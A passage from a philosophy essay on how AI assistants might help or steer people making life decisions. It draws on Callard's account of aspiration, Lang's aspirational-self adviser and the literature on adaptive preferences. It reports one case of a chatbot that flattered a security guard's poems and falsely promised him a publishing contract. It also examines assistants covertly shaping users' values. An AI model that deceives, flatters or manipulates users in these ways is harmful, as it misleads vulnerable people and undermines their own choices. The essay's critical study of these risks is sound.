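Villiger notes that someone who is happy to drift can use an AI system in place of a coin toss. It is more useful to someone who wants to commit. The trainee might discuss both careers with her assistant and realise, halfway through a reply about shift patterns, that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. The content of that reason is entirely hers. Alternatively, the assistant might include the same reason in a list of reasons for becoming a nurse, and she might adopt it.

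One could object that in the second version the trainee has handed authorship of her decision to the assistant. Villiger answers by distinguishing text from reasons. Many philosophers hold that language models don't think, so what they produce is only text. It becomes the trainee's reason if she recognises it as a reason and endorses it. If she asks which career to choose and goes along with whatever the assistant says, she hasn't recognised any reason, so she hasn't committed to anything. Villiger cites a similar argument that in medical decisions it doesn't matter whether a suggestion came from a doctor, a patient or a language model, provided people can weigh it for themselves.

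This seems right about a single reason but is less reassuring about a whole conversation, because the assistant also chooses which reasons she sees. Suppose it gives her five reasons for nursing and one for law, all of them true. She thinks carefully, rejects four of the reasons for nursing and adopts the fifth. By Villiger's standard that reason is hers. But if the assistant had reversed those numbers, she might well have adopted a reason to stay in law. To leave the choice to her, it would have to present the two careers evenly, or ask for her reasons before offering any.

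Villiger's account of hard choices also assumes that she can judge what each career is worth. She has worked in law but never as a nurse. If people can learn the value of nursing only by doing it, she doesn't yet know what she would be committing to.

### Learning to value something

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation. Aspiration is the work a person does to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. In self-cultivation, she changes herself to serve a value she already has. Callard gives an example of each from her own life. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the food they had cooked. She decided that a good guest wouldn't do this, so she set out to enjoy eating meat. This was self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and could see beforehand what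 the change was for. Her example of aspiration is her doctorate in classics. When she began it, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages and wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus partly to find out what was good about doing it.

In the 2018 chapter, Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left Wall Street for clown school. The philosopher Jean Hampton had used him as an example of someone who is the author of his own life. Callard points out that the banker had little to learn, because he already knew what he wanted, but needed the courage to resist other people's expectations. A trainee who has secretly decided to become a nurse is in much the same position. An aspirant, by contrast, needs help finding out what she wants.

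Callard explains why this can be rational with an example of two music students, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad just wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she would turn down any shortcut that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get from the class. Saying she listens for the sake of the music would overstate how much she loves it, and saying she listens for the grade would leave out her wish to appreciate it.

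Callard concludes that Jane has a single "proleptic" reason with two faces. The near face appeals to who Jane is now, and the far face reflects who she is trying to become. Jane can rationally act on this reason while knowing that her present idea of music's value is not quite right.

This account uses the later self's values as the standard, as did defenders of nudges that people will later be glad of. The aspirant looks up to the person she hopes to become and judges her own efforts by that person's values. She makes this judgment herself, whereas in Happy Parent the government used a forecast of the woman's later values to justify steering her. An aspirant can also find that what she was trying to value isn't valuable, or isn't for her. Callard, for example, calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed".

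### Why aspirants need teachers

Aspirants depend on other people more than the banker did. Callard contrasts the help they need with medical help. A patient doesn't know how to cure herself, but she knows she wants a cure and can leave the medicine to her doctor. An aspirant can't be sure she even wants the value until she has acquired it, and she can't leave the work of understanding it to a mentor. She can rely on people who already love what she is trying to love, but she should need them less over time, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

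The 2017 paper applies this to universities. On what Callard calls the parental model, teachers know what is good for their students and shape them accordingly. This suits small children but is disrespectful to adults. On the consumer model, students arrive knowing what they want and the university supplies it. This model can't be right either, because students come partly to learn what to want. Callard's best teacher used to stare at her while she spoke and then say, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find she had one. The same teacher gave up teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious what anyone else would say about it.

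Most assistants follow the consumer model, since they wait until a person wants something and then try to provide it. One that steered the trainee into nursing for her own good would follow the parental model. An assistant that treated her as an aspirant could fill in forms and find a hospital that accepts visitors, because she doesn't need to master either task, just as a patient doesn't need to master medicine. It should leave her to write the paragraph of her application about why she wants to be a nurse, because she needs to work that out herself. If she were still relying on it as heavily after a year as in the first week, something would have gone wrong.

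An assistant also probably cannot love nursing the way a good teacher loves her subject. It could partly make up for this by introducing the trainee to people who love it.

### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Several critics accept that people aspire but doubt that this takes a special kind of reason. Katsafanas describes how he came to love running. At first he hated it, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running stopped being so unpleasant, which removed a reason against it. He then discovered more to like, such as the satisfaction of keeping going despite pain. His reasons were ordinary throughout, and only the balance between them changed.

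Katsafanas also denies that a reason must have two faces just because it can't be described as the sum of two wants. A skilled athlete wants to win, and he wants opponents who might beat him. He wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by putting rocks in his socks to make winning harder. Yet nobody thinks his wish for a good match requires a new theory of reasons. Jane has trouble saying what music is worth, but Katsafanas thinks people have only a rough grasp of most of their goals.

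Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard portrays aspirants as more ignorant than they are. Even a partial grasp of a value gives them an ordinary reason to pursue it and a desire to do so. Wolfson compares them to Love in Plato's *Symposium*, who is neither wise nor ignorant and longs for wisdom. By contrast, Callard's music student doesn't seem to want to listen to any music.

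Callard anticipated part of this objection in 2017. One of her examples is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class and subscribes to the symphony. A critic will say that Bill must already have appreciated music a little, and that this explains his efforts just as valuing hospitality explained why she ate meat. Callard replies that his slight appreciation supports him only as the "spongy mud of a swamp" supports someone standing in it. She concedes that a stubborn critic will not accept this metaphor, so she turns to universities, where she thinks it is plainly wrong to treat students either as consumers who know what they want or as children whose teachers should decide for them.

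This reply doesn't refute Katsafanas, who can say that students have modest ordinary reasons to start, such as respect for people who love the subject. But it makes it plausible that their first reasons don't include their later ones, which is the point that matters most for an assistant. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, holds that one can't derive an aspirant's reasons from her current desires, however well one reasons. If so, predicting what the trainee would choose on reflection would miss the reasons she might acquire by nursing. Katsafanas's view seems to leave more room for prediction, but he learned to enjoy enduring pain by running. An assistant could have guessed from other runners' experience that he would, but could not have worked it out from the desires he started with.

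Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, raises the more practical problem that aspiring and pretending are hard to tell apart. Someone who has taken up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. People also feel pressure to have certain aspirations, such as wanting kale rather than doughnuts. So if the trainee says she loved the open day, she may mean it, or she may be saying it because people admire nurses and her assistant has been so encouraging. Thomason thinks time may make the difference clear, which is a good reason for an assistant not to rush.

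Callard adds that people can aspire only to something good. A would-be gangster who wants money and power is ambitious but not an aspirant. This requirement would stop a system from presenting Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories as an aspiration it had helped him with. But somebody has to judge which goals are good, and Thomason suspects that Callard's standard is too moralistic. Thomason's counterexample is Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock band in the world.

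### An adviser that models who the user wants to be

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, uses Callard's ideas to design an AI adviser. The adviser would collect information about its user from questionnaires, interviews and perhaps her online activity. It would then build one model of her as she is and another of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be. When she asked for advice, it would compare the models and give the answer it predicted would most likely narrow the gap between them.

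Suppose a user asks an adviser whether to eat the meat dish her generous host has offered. The adviser answers that the person she wants to be is a vegetarian, and she disagrees. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong from the start, or she may have changed. She may also still want to be a vegetarian and be making excuses because the food smells good. If the adviser sticks to its model, it may hold her to values she has outgrown, but if it accepts whatever she says, it may give in to every passing temptation. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

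Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons and neither simply defers. If the user says she never held the value, the model was probably wrong, and if she says she no longer holds it, she has probably changed. To find out whether she is fooling herself, the adviser can ask what she was feeling when it made the suggestion, or whether she has met demanding standards before. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests that she has really changed.

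By default, the adviser supports the values the person endorses when she deliberates. Lang recognises that these may be the ones that ought to give way. In Mark Twain's novel, for example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that doing so is wrong.

The adviser also asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. This may be sensible when someone is making excuses, but it is hardest on the people Callard describes, such as Jane, who can't say what she hopes to get from music. The trainee would also be asked for more justification if she told her adviser last year that she wanted to become a partner, and now feels drawn to nursing but can't say why.

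Lang intends this as friction, not a veto, and asks the user to justify only the claim that she has changed, not the new value. This is a modest burden when an adviser only talks, but a proactive assistant acts on its model of the user. If it leaves that model unchanged while the trainee looks for the right words, it may keep filling her calendar with events for future partners. It would do better to stop acting on a disputed model until they have resolved the dispute.

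### Whether the model steers the user

Lang accepts that the adviser may influence the values it is meant to describe, and calls this the interference problem. People often trust machines more than they should. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may believe a false claim about who she wants to be, and the claim may then come true. The risk is higher for people who consult the adviser constantly or who are impressionable or socially isolated, and when the adviser exploits biases or plays on emotions. Lang would let users choose how strongly the adviser may influence them. By default, it would use only text and make only factual claims, worded as neutrally as possible. Lang adds that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers and friends already influence us, often without our consent.

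Some influence comes from the adviser's design, and careful wording would not remove it. Lang acknowledges that a person's idea of who she wants to be may be incomplete. If the trainee has said only that she wants to look after people, the adviser has to fill in some details before it can tell how to bring her closer to that. If it fills in "nurse", it will suggest the open day. She may go, enjoy it and read more about nursing, which will narrow the gap between the adviser's model of her as she is and its model of who she wants to be. If it had filled in "legal aid lawyer", it would have suggested a day at a legal aid clinic, and the gap might have narrowed just as much. Because the gap can narrow under either aim, a narrower gap shows only that she is following the advice, and the aim may not have been hers.

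The form of the advice may make it harder to reject. Lang's adviser tells a user what it thinks she would say to herself if she were more like the person she wished to be, never simply what she ought to do. The trainee will find this harder to ignore than a friend's opinion that she should be a nurse, particularly when the adviser can attribute her disagreement to weakness of will. Lang requires the adviser to explain its doubts and give way to adequate evidence, but the adviser still judges whether her evidence is adequate.

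The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this is true only of advisers that dictate to their users, and that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. The reply seems only partly successful, because the reasoning in Lang's design starts from an aim the adviser has already predicted.

To check how far the aim comes from the user, developers could have the adviser build several models of her aspirational self from the same evidence and compare the advice each one leads to. If all of them lead to a chat with a former colleague who changed careers, the adviser can suggest it without choosing a future for her. If one leads to nursing school and another to legal aid, the evidence doesn't settle who she wants to be, and the adviser should show her both or ask. The check would miss any mistake the models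 shared. Lang has not built the adviser, so there is no data on how strongly it would steer people.

### The appearance of a decision

Another critic doubts that this kind of help leaves the decision with the user. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can give people the appearance of having made a life decision while weakening their ability to make one. Ji starts from Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting, which Ji understands as confronting a transformative decision as one's own. People can also enter a new life by being coerced into it, which Ji calls conversion, or by drifting into it. AI can move people in these ways while preserving the outward signs of opting, because the user still sees a list of possibilities, picks one and applies. Even if the list is long, the system may have made one future look like the only realistic choice.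 A happy outcome doesn't show that she opted, since people can also drift into lives that satisfy them.

Ji accepts that teachers, families and markets have always shaped aspirations, in loose ways that leave people room to experiment, be disappointed and change their minds. But Ji worries about "algorithmic compression", in which AI quickly turns vague and revisable influences into a definite plan. Suppose the trainee mentions nursing on Monday evening, and by Tuesday morning her assistant has ranked the courses, worked out a budget and drafted her resignation letter. She may feel she has decided, although she has hardly begun to think about what she would be giving up.

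Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems and then promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract with a 30 percent royalty. It told him where to meet an agent to sign it, but the meeting never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji's more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, though AI is also automating the simpler programming tasks that graduates used to start on.

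Neither case is strong evidence for a new kind of harm. The chatbot told the guard false things, which explains most of what happened to him. The student might have received the same advice from parents or a careers office, and the job market would have changed anyway. Ji recognises that the guard's case is extreme, and argues that familiar harms such as false information can contribute to the illusion. But the argument is conceptual, and Ji does not compare people who made such decisions with and without AI.

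Ji also gives no clear way to tell compression from efficient help, which saves time too. Callard's comparison with medicine suggests one. The trainee loses nothing she needed if she saves three weeks because the assistant fills in her forms, but if she saves them because it tells her what she finds meaningful, she has skipped the work of finding out.

Ji asks three things of AI systems and the institutions that use them. Under "existential honesty", an assistant that estimates the trainee's chance of getting into nursing school would also tell her that it can't predict what being a nurse will come to mean to her. "Ecological rationality" requires it to fit its guidance to her circumstances, including how well she could cope with a mistake. "Counterfactual reparation" requires it to keep alternatives visible before she commits, record the assumptions behind its advice, and help her return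 if the path fails. For example, before drafting her resignation letter, the assistant might find out whether her firm would hold her place for a year.

These protections matter most to people with little other help. Someone with supportive relatives and experienced colleagues can treat an assistant's suggestion as one opinion among many. Ji warns that the assistant may become the main guide to the future for someone with few people to ask, and that a wrong choice may use up money and time she can't replace. But she may also have the most to gain from hearing about possibilities nobody around her has mentioned. If an assistant held back to let her settle her own goals, she would have to rely on what her surroundings had already taught her to want.

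## Correcting wants that were shaped by poor options

At seventeen, a hospital cleaner wanted to be a nurse. Her family needed her wages and the nearest college was two hours away, so she went to work instead. At thirty-five she says that nurses have a miserable life and that she wouldn't want it. Her assistant can see her searches and calendar, which show only that she looks for cleaning shifts that pay slightly more. If it serves her present goals, it will find her those shifts, and she will probably be glad of them later. She thinks she settled the question of nursing years ago, and if she spent a weekend reconsidering it, she might well reach the same answer.

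Some philosophers and economists hold that a helper shouldn't accept a want like hers without question, because poor options shaped it. They disagree about what is wrong with such wants, and so about what anyone may do to change them.

### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster gave these wants their usual name, adaptive preferences. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he wouldn't get any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

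The problem would remain even if the fox knew the grapes were sweet and just stopped wanting them. He would have no false belief to correct, and all his wants would be satisfied. If satisfaction is all that matters, it makes no difference whether someone helps him reach the grapes or gets him to stop wanting them.

Still, giving up on what one can't have is sometimes sensible. La Fontaine, whose version of the fable Elster quotes, ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Elster accepts such adjustment when people do it deliberately, which he calls character planning. A person sees that her options are limited and works on her tastes until she wants something she can have. The cleaner could have done this by looking for what was good about her job. In adaptive preference formation, the change happens "behind the back" of the person, and Elster adds that people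 tend to give up more than they need to. Character planning usually leads people to value what they can have more highly, while adaptive preference formation usually leads them to think less of what they can't have, which fits the cleaner's remark about nurses.

Elster thinks that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains why, and that none of his ways of separating them from character planning works. In one place Elster treats adaptation as a purely causal process and character planning as a deliberate strategy, but deliberate changes have causes too. Elsewhere the difference seems to be that adaptation is unconscious. Yet people rarely decide to be hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this makes eating and sleeping a threat to their autonomy. Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences,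 while character planning is guided by a person's preferences about her own preferences. Colburn tests this against Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has a stronger wish not to have such disobedient wants. On Elster's third account, she is planning her character if she suppresses her reluctance. But her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptive preference, acquired because her society offered so little to independent women.

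Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences result from covert influence. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain what a person wants once she knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they find out about the frames, they may still want it, but either for some other reason or as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning is never covert, because the person knows what she is doing and why.

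An assistant could therefore suggest to the cleaner that she may think badly of nursing because she never had the chance to do it. If she then gives up that opinion, it was like the fox's opinion of the grapes. If she answers that it may have started that way, but that she now finishes work at two and has built her family's life around that, she has reasons of her own. The test can mislead, because people can invent reasons after the fact, and the suggestion may insult them enough that they do.

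Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person's preferences coherent. As Colburn explains it, the fox changes his mind about these grapes without any reasoning about what makes grapes good. Colburn rejects this account because some adaptive preferences don't show such a mismatch. A mismatch may still be a useful clue. If the cleaner admires people who look after the sick and envies her sister's work in a care home, but ranks nursing near the bottom, an assistant would have some reason to ask about it.

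### Contentment under bad conditions

Colburn's account doesn't apply to someone who knows why she gave up. If the cleaner said, "I stopped wanting it because we had no money," nothing would be hidden from her, but she would still have had too few options. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates Elster's complaint about autonomy from the criticism made by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose main concern is that contentment is poor evidence of how well someone is doing.

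Sen has often cited a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only about one in forty described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. A government that used these answers to decide where to send doctors would have given priority to the men. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the general pattern as subjective wellbeing that is higher than a person's circumstances warrant, and treats Elster's fox as only one form of it. The fox wanted the grapes and then rejected them to escape the discomfort of wanting something he couldn't have. In another form, the person never develops the want at all, as when a girl doesn't hope to become a doctor because she has never heard of a woman being one.

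Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. They would ask whether the cleaner could become a nurse, as well as whether she wants to. Nussbaum lists central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure, including bodily health, education of the senses and imagination, and some control over one's surroundings. The list lets her say that a woman is badly off even if the woman disagrees. This is a moderate form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people whatever they want.

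The philosopher Serene Khader builds the perfectionist standard into her definition of an adaptive preference. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would expect her not to have formed it under better ones. The cleaner's preference for cleaning over nursing meets the second criterion and may meet the third. But if the job pays enough to live on and doesn't ruin her health, her preference is consistent with basic flourishing, so it isn't adaptive in Khader's sense. It would be different if she had injured her back and refused treatment because she thought people like her shouldn't make a fuss.

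Khader's definition thus excludes most modest lives, which seems an advantage. It also excludes the cleaner's loss of ambition, which Elster might count as a case for correction. Anyone troubled by that loss has to explain why being able to live decently isn't enough.

Khader thinks that outsiders who judge a want to be distorted should treat that judgment as a suspicion and deliberate with the people concerned before acting on it. What looks like a distorted want is often a bargain. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may believe that she deserves less food, or she may not believe this and eat last to keep the peace with people she depends on. Only she is likely to know which is true, and the answer affects what would help her. Talking to her about what she deserves might help in the first case, but in the second she would learn nothing from it and might need an income of her own.

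### Whose standard decides

Everyone adapts their wants to their circumstances, so it is hard to treat adaptation as a defect. The trainee lawyer doesn't grieve that she will never be an Olympic gymnast, and nobody thinks this is a problem. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that early living conditions shape people's core values, along with surveys that link generational differences in values to economic security. If that is right, adjusting to circumstances is an ordinary way for both rich and poor people to acquire values.

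The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many of the preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes. He thinks they can be fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the bad ones. He thinks that if the cleaner considers her preference for her present job and approves of it, others should respect it. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, also denies Elster's claim that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality.

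Critics can reply with Friedman's example of a wife who approves of obedience. If she appraised her reluctance to wash the dishes, she would judge it by the wish to obey that she was brought up to have, and condemn it. This is a serious difficulty for Bruckner in cases of severe and lifelong deprivation. But the reply is awkward for his critics too, because if a person's appraisal doesn't count when her circumstances shaped it, nothing she says can count in her favour, and whoever is correcting her never has to stop.

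A related complaint is that the label insults people by implying that they don't know their own minds. Scholars have applied it mostly to poor women in poor countries. Khader's approach answers some of this, because she doesn't infer from a bad preference that the person lacks autonomy. A woman can reason perfectly well and still make a choice that harms her because her options are terrible. But an assistant could repeat the insult if it applied the label automatically. If it learned to discount what people in certain postcodes say, it would be making what King calls a presumptuous inference, based on what most people like them are supposed to want. It would probably still take the trainee's wish for a partnership at face value, though she may have formed it by adapting to an office where everyone talked about making partner.

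An outsider's list of goods may still be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, is fairly optimistic about this. He notes that people disagree deeply about which ends are rational, but that most accept some core elements of wellbeing, such as physical health, nutrition, shelter, education and social relationships, and that measures based on capabilities have won some agreement across cultures. But people agree much less about how much each thing matters than about whether it matters at all. The cleaner has to weigh the extra education and pay she would get from nursing against the afternoons with her children that cleaning gives her, and a list that includes both education and family doesn't rank them.

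Some recent work on AI goes well beyond a minimal list. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies toward dysfunction. It attributes this to biological and cultural evolution, which fitted human values for short-term survival in small tribes. Like the argument about the fox, this counts a want's origin against it. But deprivation affects only some wants of some people, while evolution shaped everyone's, including those of whoever writes the list. The argument therefore gives a reason for suspicion but doesn't show which aspirations deserve more trust, and it can't show this by appealing to their origins.

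*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues more narrowly that satisfying preferences can conflict with users' ultimate goals, for example when someone prefers flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. This standard is easier to accept because it is partly the user's own, but it doesn't help with someone whose ultimate goals have themselves shrunk. The paper also criticises work on AI safety for relying on unacknowledged values. Perfectionists can make a similar point about assistants that serve wants as they find them. Treating better shifts as all the cleaner wants is also an undefended judgment about what is good for her.

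Kanwal and Tran add that many institutions already try to change people's wants. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. They argue that people see this shaping as a necessary response to distorted preferences, not as an intrusion. These precedents are useful but limited. Many smokers already want to stop, so a campaign against smoking often supports a want they already have, and voters can argue about what schools teach. An assistant that quietly tried to raise one woman's ambitions could not point to an existing want or to public debate to justify itself.

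### Bad at seventeen, good at thirty-five

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that whether an adaptive preference is prudentially bad can depend on the time from which one asks. A preference is prudentially bad if it is bad for the person's own interests, leaving aside whether anyone acted wrongly. Terlazzo argues that if transformative experiences are possible, the same adaptive preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another, and even a worrying one can, in an important sense, be good for her.

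The cleaner's life shows how this could happen. Suppose that she would give these values to the two lives:

| Point of view | Life as a cleaner | Life as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| At seventeen | 40 | 90 |
| At thirty-five, as a cleaner | 70 | 30 |
| At thirty-five, if she had become a nurse | 20 | 85 |

At seventeen, she would object to coming to prefer cleaning, because the change would reconcile her to a life she values at 40, though she wants one she values at 90. At thirty-five, her preference for cleaning suits her because it fits her friends, her habits and her children, whose routine depends on her hours. She would lose 40 points by her present values if she changed careers. Both judgments use her own values, so neither needs an outsider's list. They don't contradict each other, because she makes them at different points in her life.

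This helps to separate a complaint about how a want arose from a case for changing it. The cleaner can say it was unfair that she never had the chance to train without wanting to train now. A college deciding whether to offer bursaries should listen to the seventeen-year-olds, whose loss can still be prevented, and shouldn't be reassured by how contented the thirty-five-year-olds are.

An assistant that meets her at thirty-five is in a harder position. Appealing to what she wanted at seventeen would be lock-in, because it would hold her to an ambition she has lost. The assistant might instead push her to retrain, predicting that she would come to share the values in the bottom row and be glad of the push. This is the reasoning behind the nudge in Pettigrew's Happy Parent, and it has the same weakness, because the change itself would produce her approval. Even if the assistant is right that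 poverty distorted her wants, that wouldn't entitle it to transform them again.

If she rates nursing at 30 only because she believes that nurses are miserable, and would rate it at 90 after one honest conversation with a nurse, then she has a mistaken belief and hasn't become a different person. Correcting that belief would be ordinary help. The idea that her preference has become good for her is persuasive only if the preference has become part of the life she values.

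The argument from transformation also seems less persuasive for preferences that keep people below a decent minimum. An untreated back injury will still hurt at thirty-five and at fifty, even if someone has fully accepted the pain. Khader's standard is a clearer guide here than the woman's changing values, because damage to her health is bad for her at every age. The argument works best above that minimum, where a good life depends more on what a person has come to care about.

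### What choices under narrow options reveal

Gabriel applies the idea of adaptive preferences to AI systems that infer what people want from what they choose. He quotes Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up in better circumstances. He warns that a system that responds to that person's preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

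He also points to two limits on what behaviour can reveal. Choices are reliable evidence only about the options people actually face, and many different sets of wants would explain the same behaviour. Suppose the cleaner had three job offers, two for cleaning and one in a kitchen, and took the cleaning job with the earlier finish. Her choice shows that she preferred it to the other two, but not whether she would rank nursing above or below all three, because nobody offered her a place.

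An assistant might fill this gap by looking at similar people, but those people may have had the same narrow options. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how social media platforms typically decide what to show. Software first cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that a user might like. It then ranks those by how likely she is to engage with them, based mostly on her past behaviour and on how similar users responded to similar items. If a nursing course isn't among the 500, she can't click on it.

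Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 hospital cleaners would enrol on a funded nursing course if they saw one. The system has never shown them one, so none of them has clicked on one, and because none has clicked, the system keeps leaving these courses out. It records no enrolments, just as it would if none of the 1,000 were interested in nursing, so its data can't distinguish the two cases.

The assistant may then make the narrowing worse. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". If the assistant finds the cleaner a better shift every few months, each new shift makes her present work a little more comfortable and gives her less reason to look for other work. She benefits from each shift, so neither she nor the developers would see anything wrong.

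Looking for a better kind of preference only partly solves this. Brown argues that recommender systems often frustrate people's second-order desires, their wants about what to want, because they learn from uninformative behaviour. His example is a lawyer who went into law to please her parents and would really like to be a painter. An assistant could learn something useful by asking her what she wants to want, but Friedman's wife would answer that she wants to be obedient. Gabriel considers using the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, but objects that a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including things that harm them. Information would help the cleaner if she was wrong about nurses, but it wouldn't necessarily give an ambition to someone who had never had one.

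Gabriel is more favourable to serving people's objective interests, at least as a limit on what AI may do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly suggests that assistants built to satisfy desires may be easier to direct toward spurious objectives than assistants built around a list of what is good for people. But it also says assistants should respect users' stated wishes, and it calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term wellbeing one of the most important open questions in their design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that other people's preferences and norms help to form our own, so each of us could have had several different sets of preferences. Without some further view about what matters, it isn't clear which of them an AI should serve.

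If the assistant serves the cleaner's wants as they are, it helps keep her options narrow, but if it tries to correct them, it steers her by a standard she may not share.

### Changing the options instead

One possible solution is to improve the cleaner's options without trying to change what she wants. The assistant could find a part-time nursing course near her home and a bursary that covers the fees and replaces some of her wages. If she disliked nursing only because it was out of reach, as the fox disliked the grapes, her dislike may well fade. If she still prefers cleaning, her refusal will be much better evidence of what she wants than anything in her search history, because she will have turned down something she could have had.

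This fits the accounts that otherwise disagree. Elster would no longer need to worry that she was reacting to an impossibility, Sen and Nussbaum would see her gain a capability, and Bruckner could accept whatever she then decided. Ruan's general theory also supports this. It measures a system's value by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what they would have had without it, and gives no special weight to their initial preferences.

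A person may be unable to take up a new option that an assistant shows her. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) stresses conversion factors, the conditions a person needs to turn a resource into something she can actually do. It argues that a technology expands a capability only where these conditions are in place, so developers should ask which of them they assume their users have. To take up a nursing course, the cleaner might need a maths qualification, a reliable bus, someone to look after her children in the evenings and a manager who will change her rota. An assistant could find the bus times and help her prepare for the maths exam, but it couldn't provide the childcare or make the manager agree.

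If the assistant ignores this, widening the options it shows her can do harm. Suppose it shows her twenty nursing courses she could not attend, and she scrolls past them all. Its records will show that she refused twenty chances to take up nursing. A preference she formed because she had no options will look like one she formed despite having plenty, and the assistant will have more reason than before to send her cleaning shifts.

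Adding options can also lead people away from the good ones. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) notes that recommender systems learn more about users by showing them a diverse range of items, but that larger pools are more likely to contain something tempting that keeps people from choosing what would enrich them more. A system therefore has to balance learning about its users against serving them well. This could be especially hard on people who are short of money, since research that Kanwal and Tran discuss finds that scarcity makes people favor immediate relief. If the cleaner's screen offered a funded course that started in September and an extra night shift that paid on Friday, she might take the shift every week until the course was full.

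If the assistant leaves out the night shift or puts the course first, it is choosing what she sees based on a view about what would be good for her. Adding options also requires a standard, because the assistant could show a hospital cleaner thousands of courses and would have to explain why it chose nursing over plumbing. But that standard can be looser. The assistant needs to judge only that nursing is worth having available, which is easier to defend than the judgment that she ought to want it. She can also reject the option without having to resist any effort to change her mind.

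Her peace of mind is also at risk. Suppose she values her present life at 70, and finding out about the course brings this down to 50 because she now sees what she could have had. If she gets a place, she may gain a great deal. If the bursary falls through in August, she will still be a cleaner, but one who once again wants to be a nurse, and it will be harder to deny La Fontaine's suggestion that the fox did better to call the grapes sour than to complain. Sen and Nussbaum could reply that discontent is sometimes accurate and that people who don't feel it rarely demand anything better. That is a good reason not to hide the course from her, but the risk of disappointment is a reason for the assistant to check that the money exists before it raises her hopes.

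An individual assistant can do little about some obstacles. If the college is two hours away, helping one cleaner apply still leaves the next seventeen-year-old with the same journey. The hospital could train its own cleaners, or the government could pay for evening classes, and either might do more to prevent adaptive preferences than any amount of personal advice. With users' permission, the developers of an assistant used by thousands of cleaners could at least find out where those cleaners get stuck.

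The assistant could follow Khader and begin by asking the cleaner herself what has put her off nursing and what would have to change for her to consider it. If she mentions fees, it can look for a bursary, and if she says that she likes being home when her children finish school, it has learned something her search history didn't show. Brown argues that people learn more about themselves from recommendations when they know the reasons for them and can control the system that makes them. So the assistant should say that it brought up the course because she works in a hospital and a local bursary has just opened, and it should let her turn such suggestions off. If she has a place on the course, money for the fees, childcare and a willing manager, and still says no, the assistant has good reason to go back to looking for better shifts.

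## Whether help can be neutral

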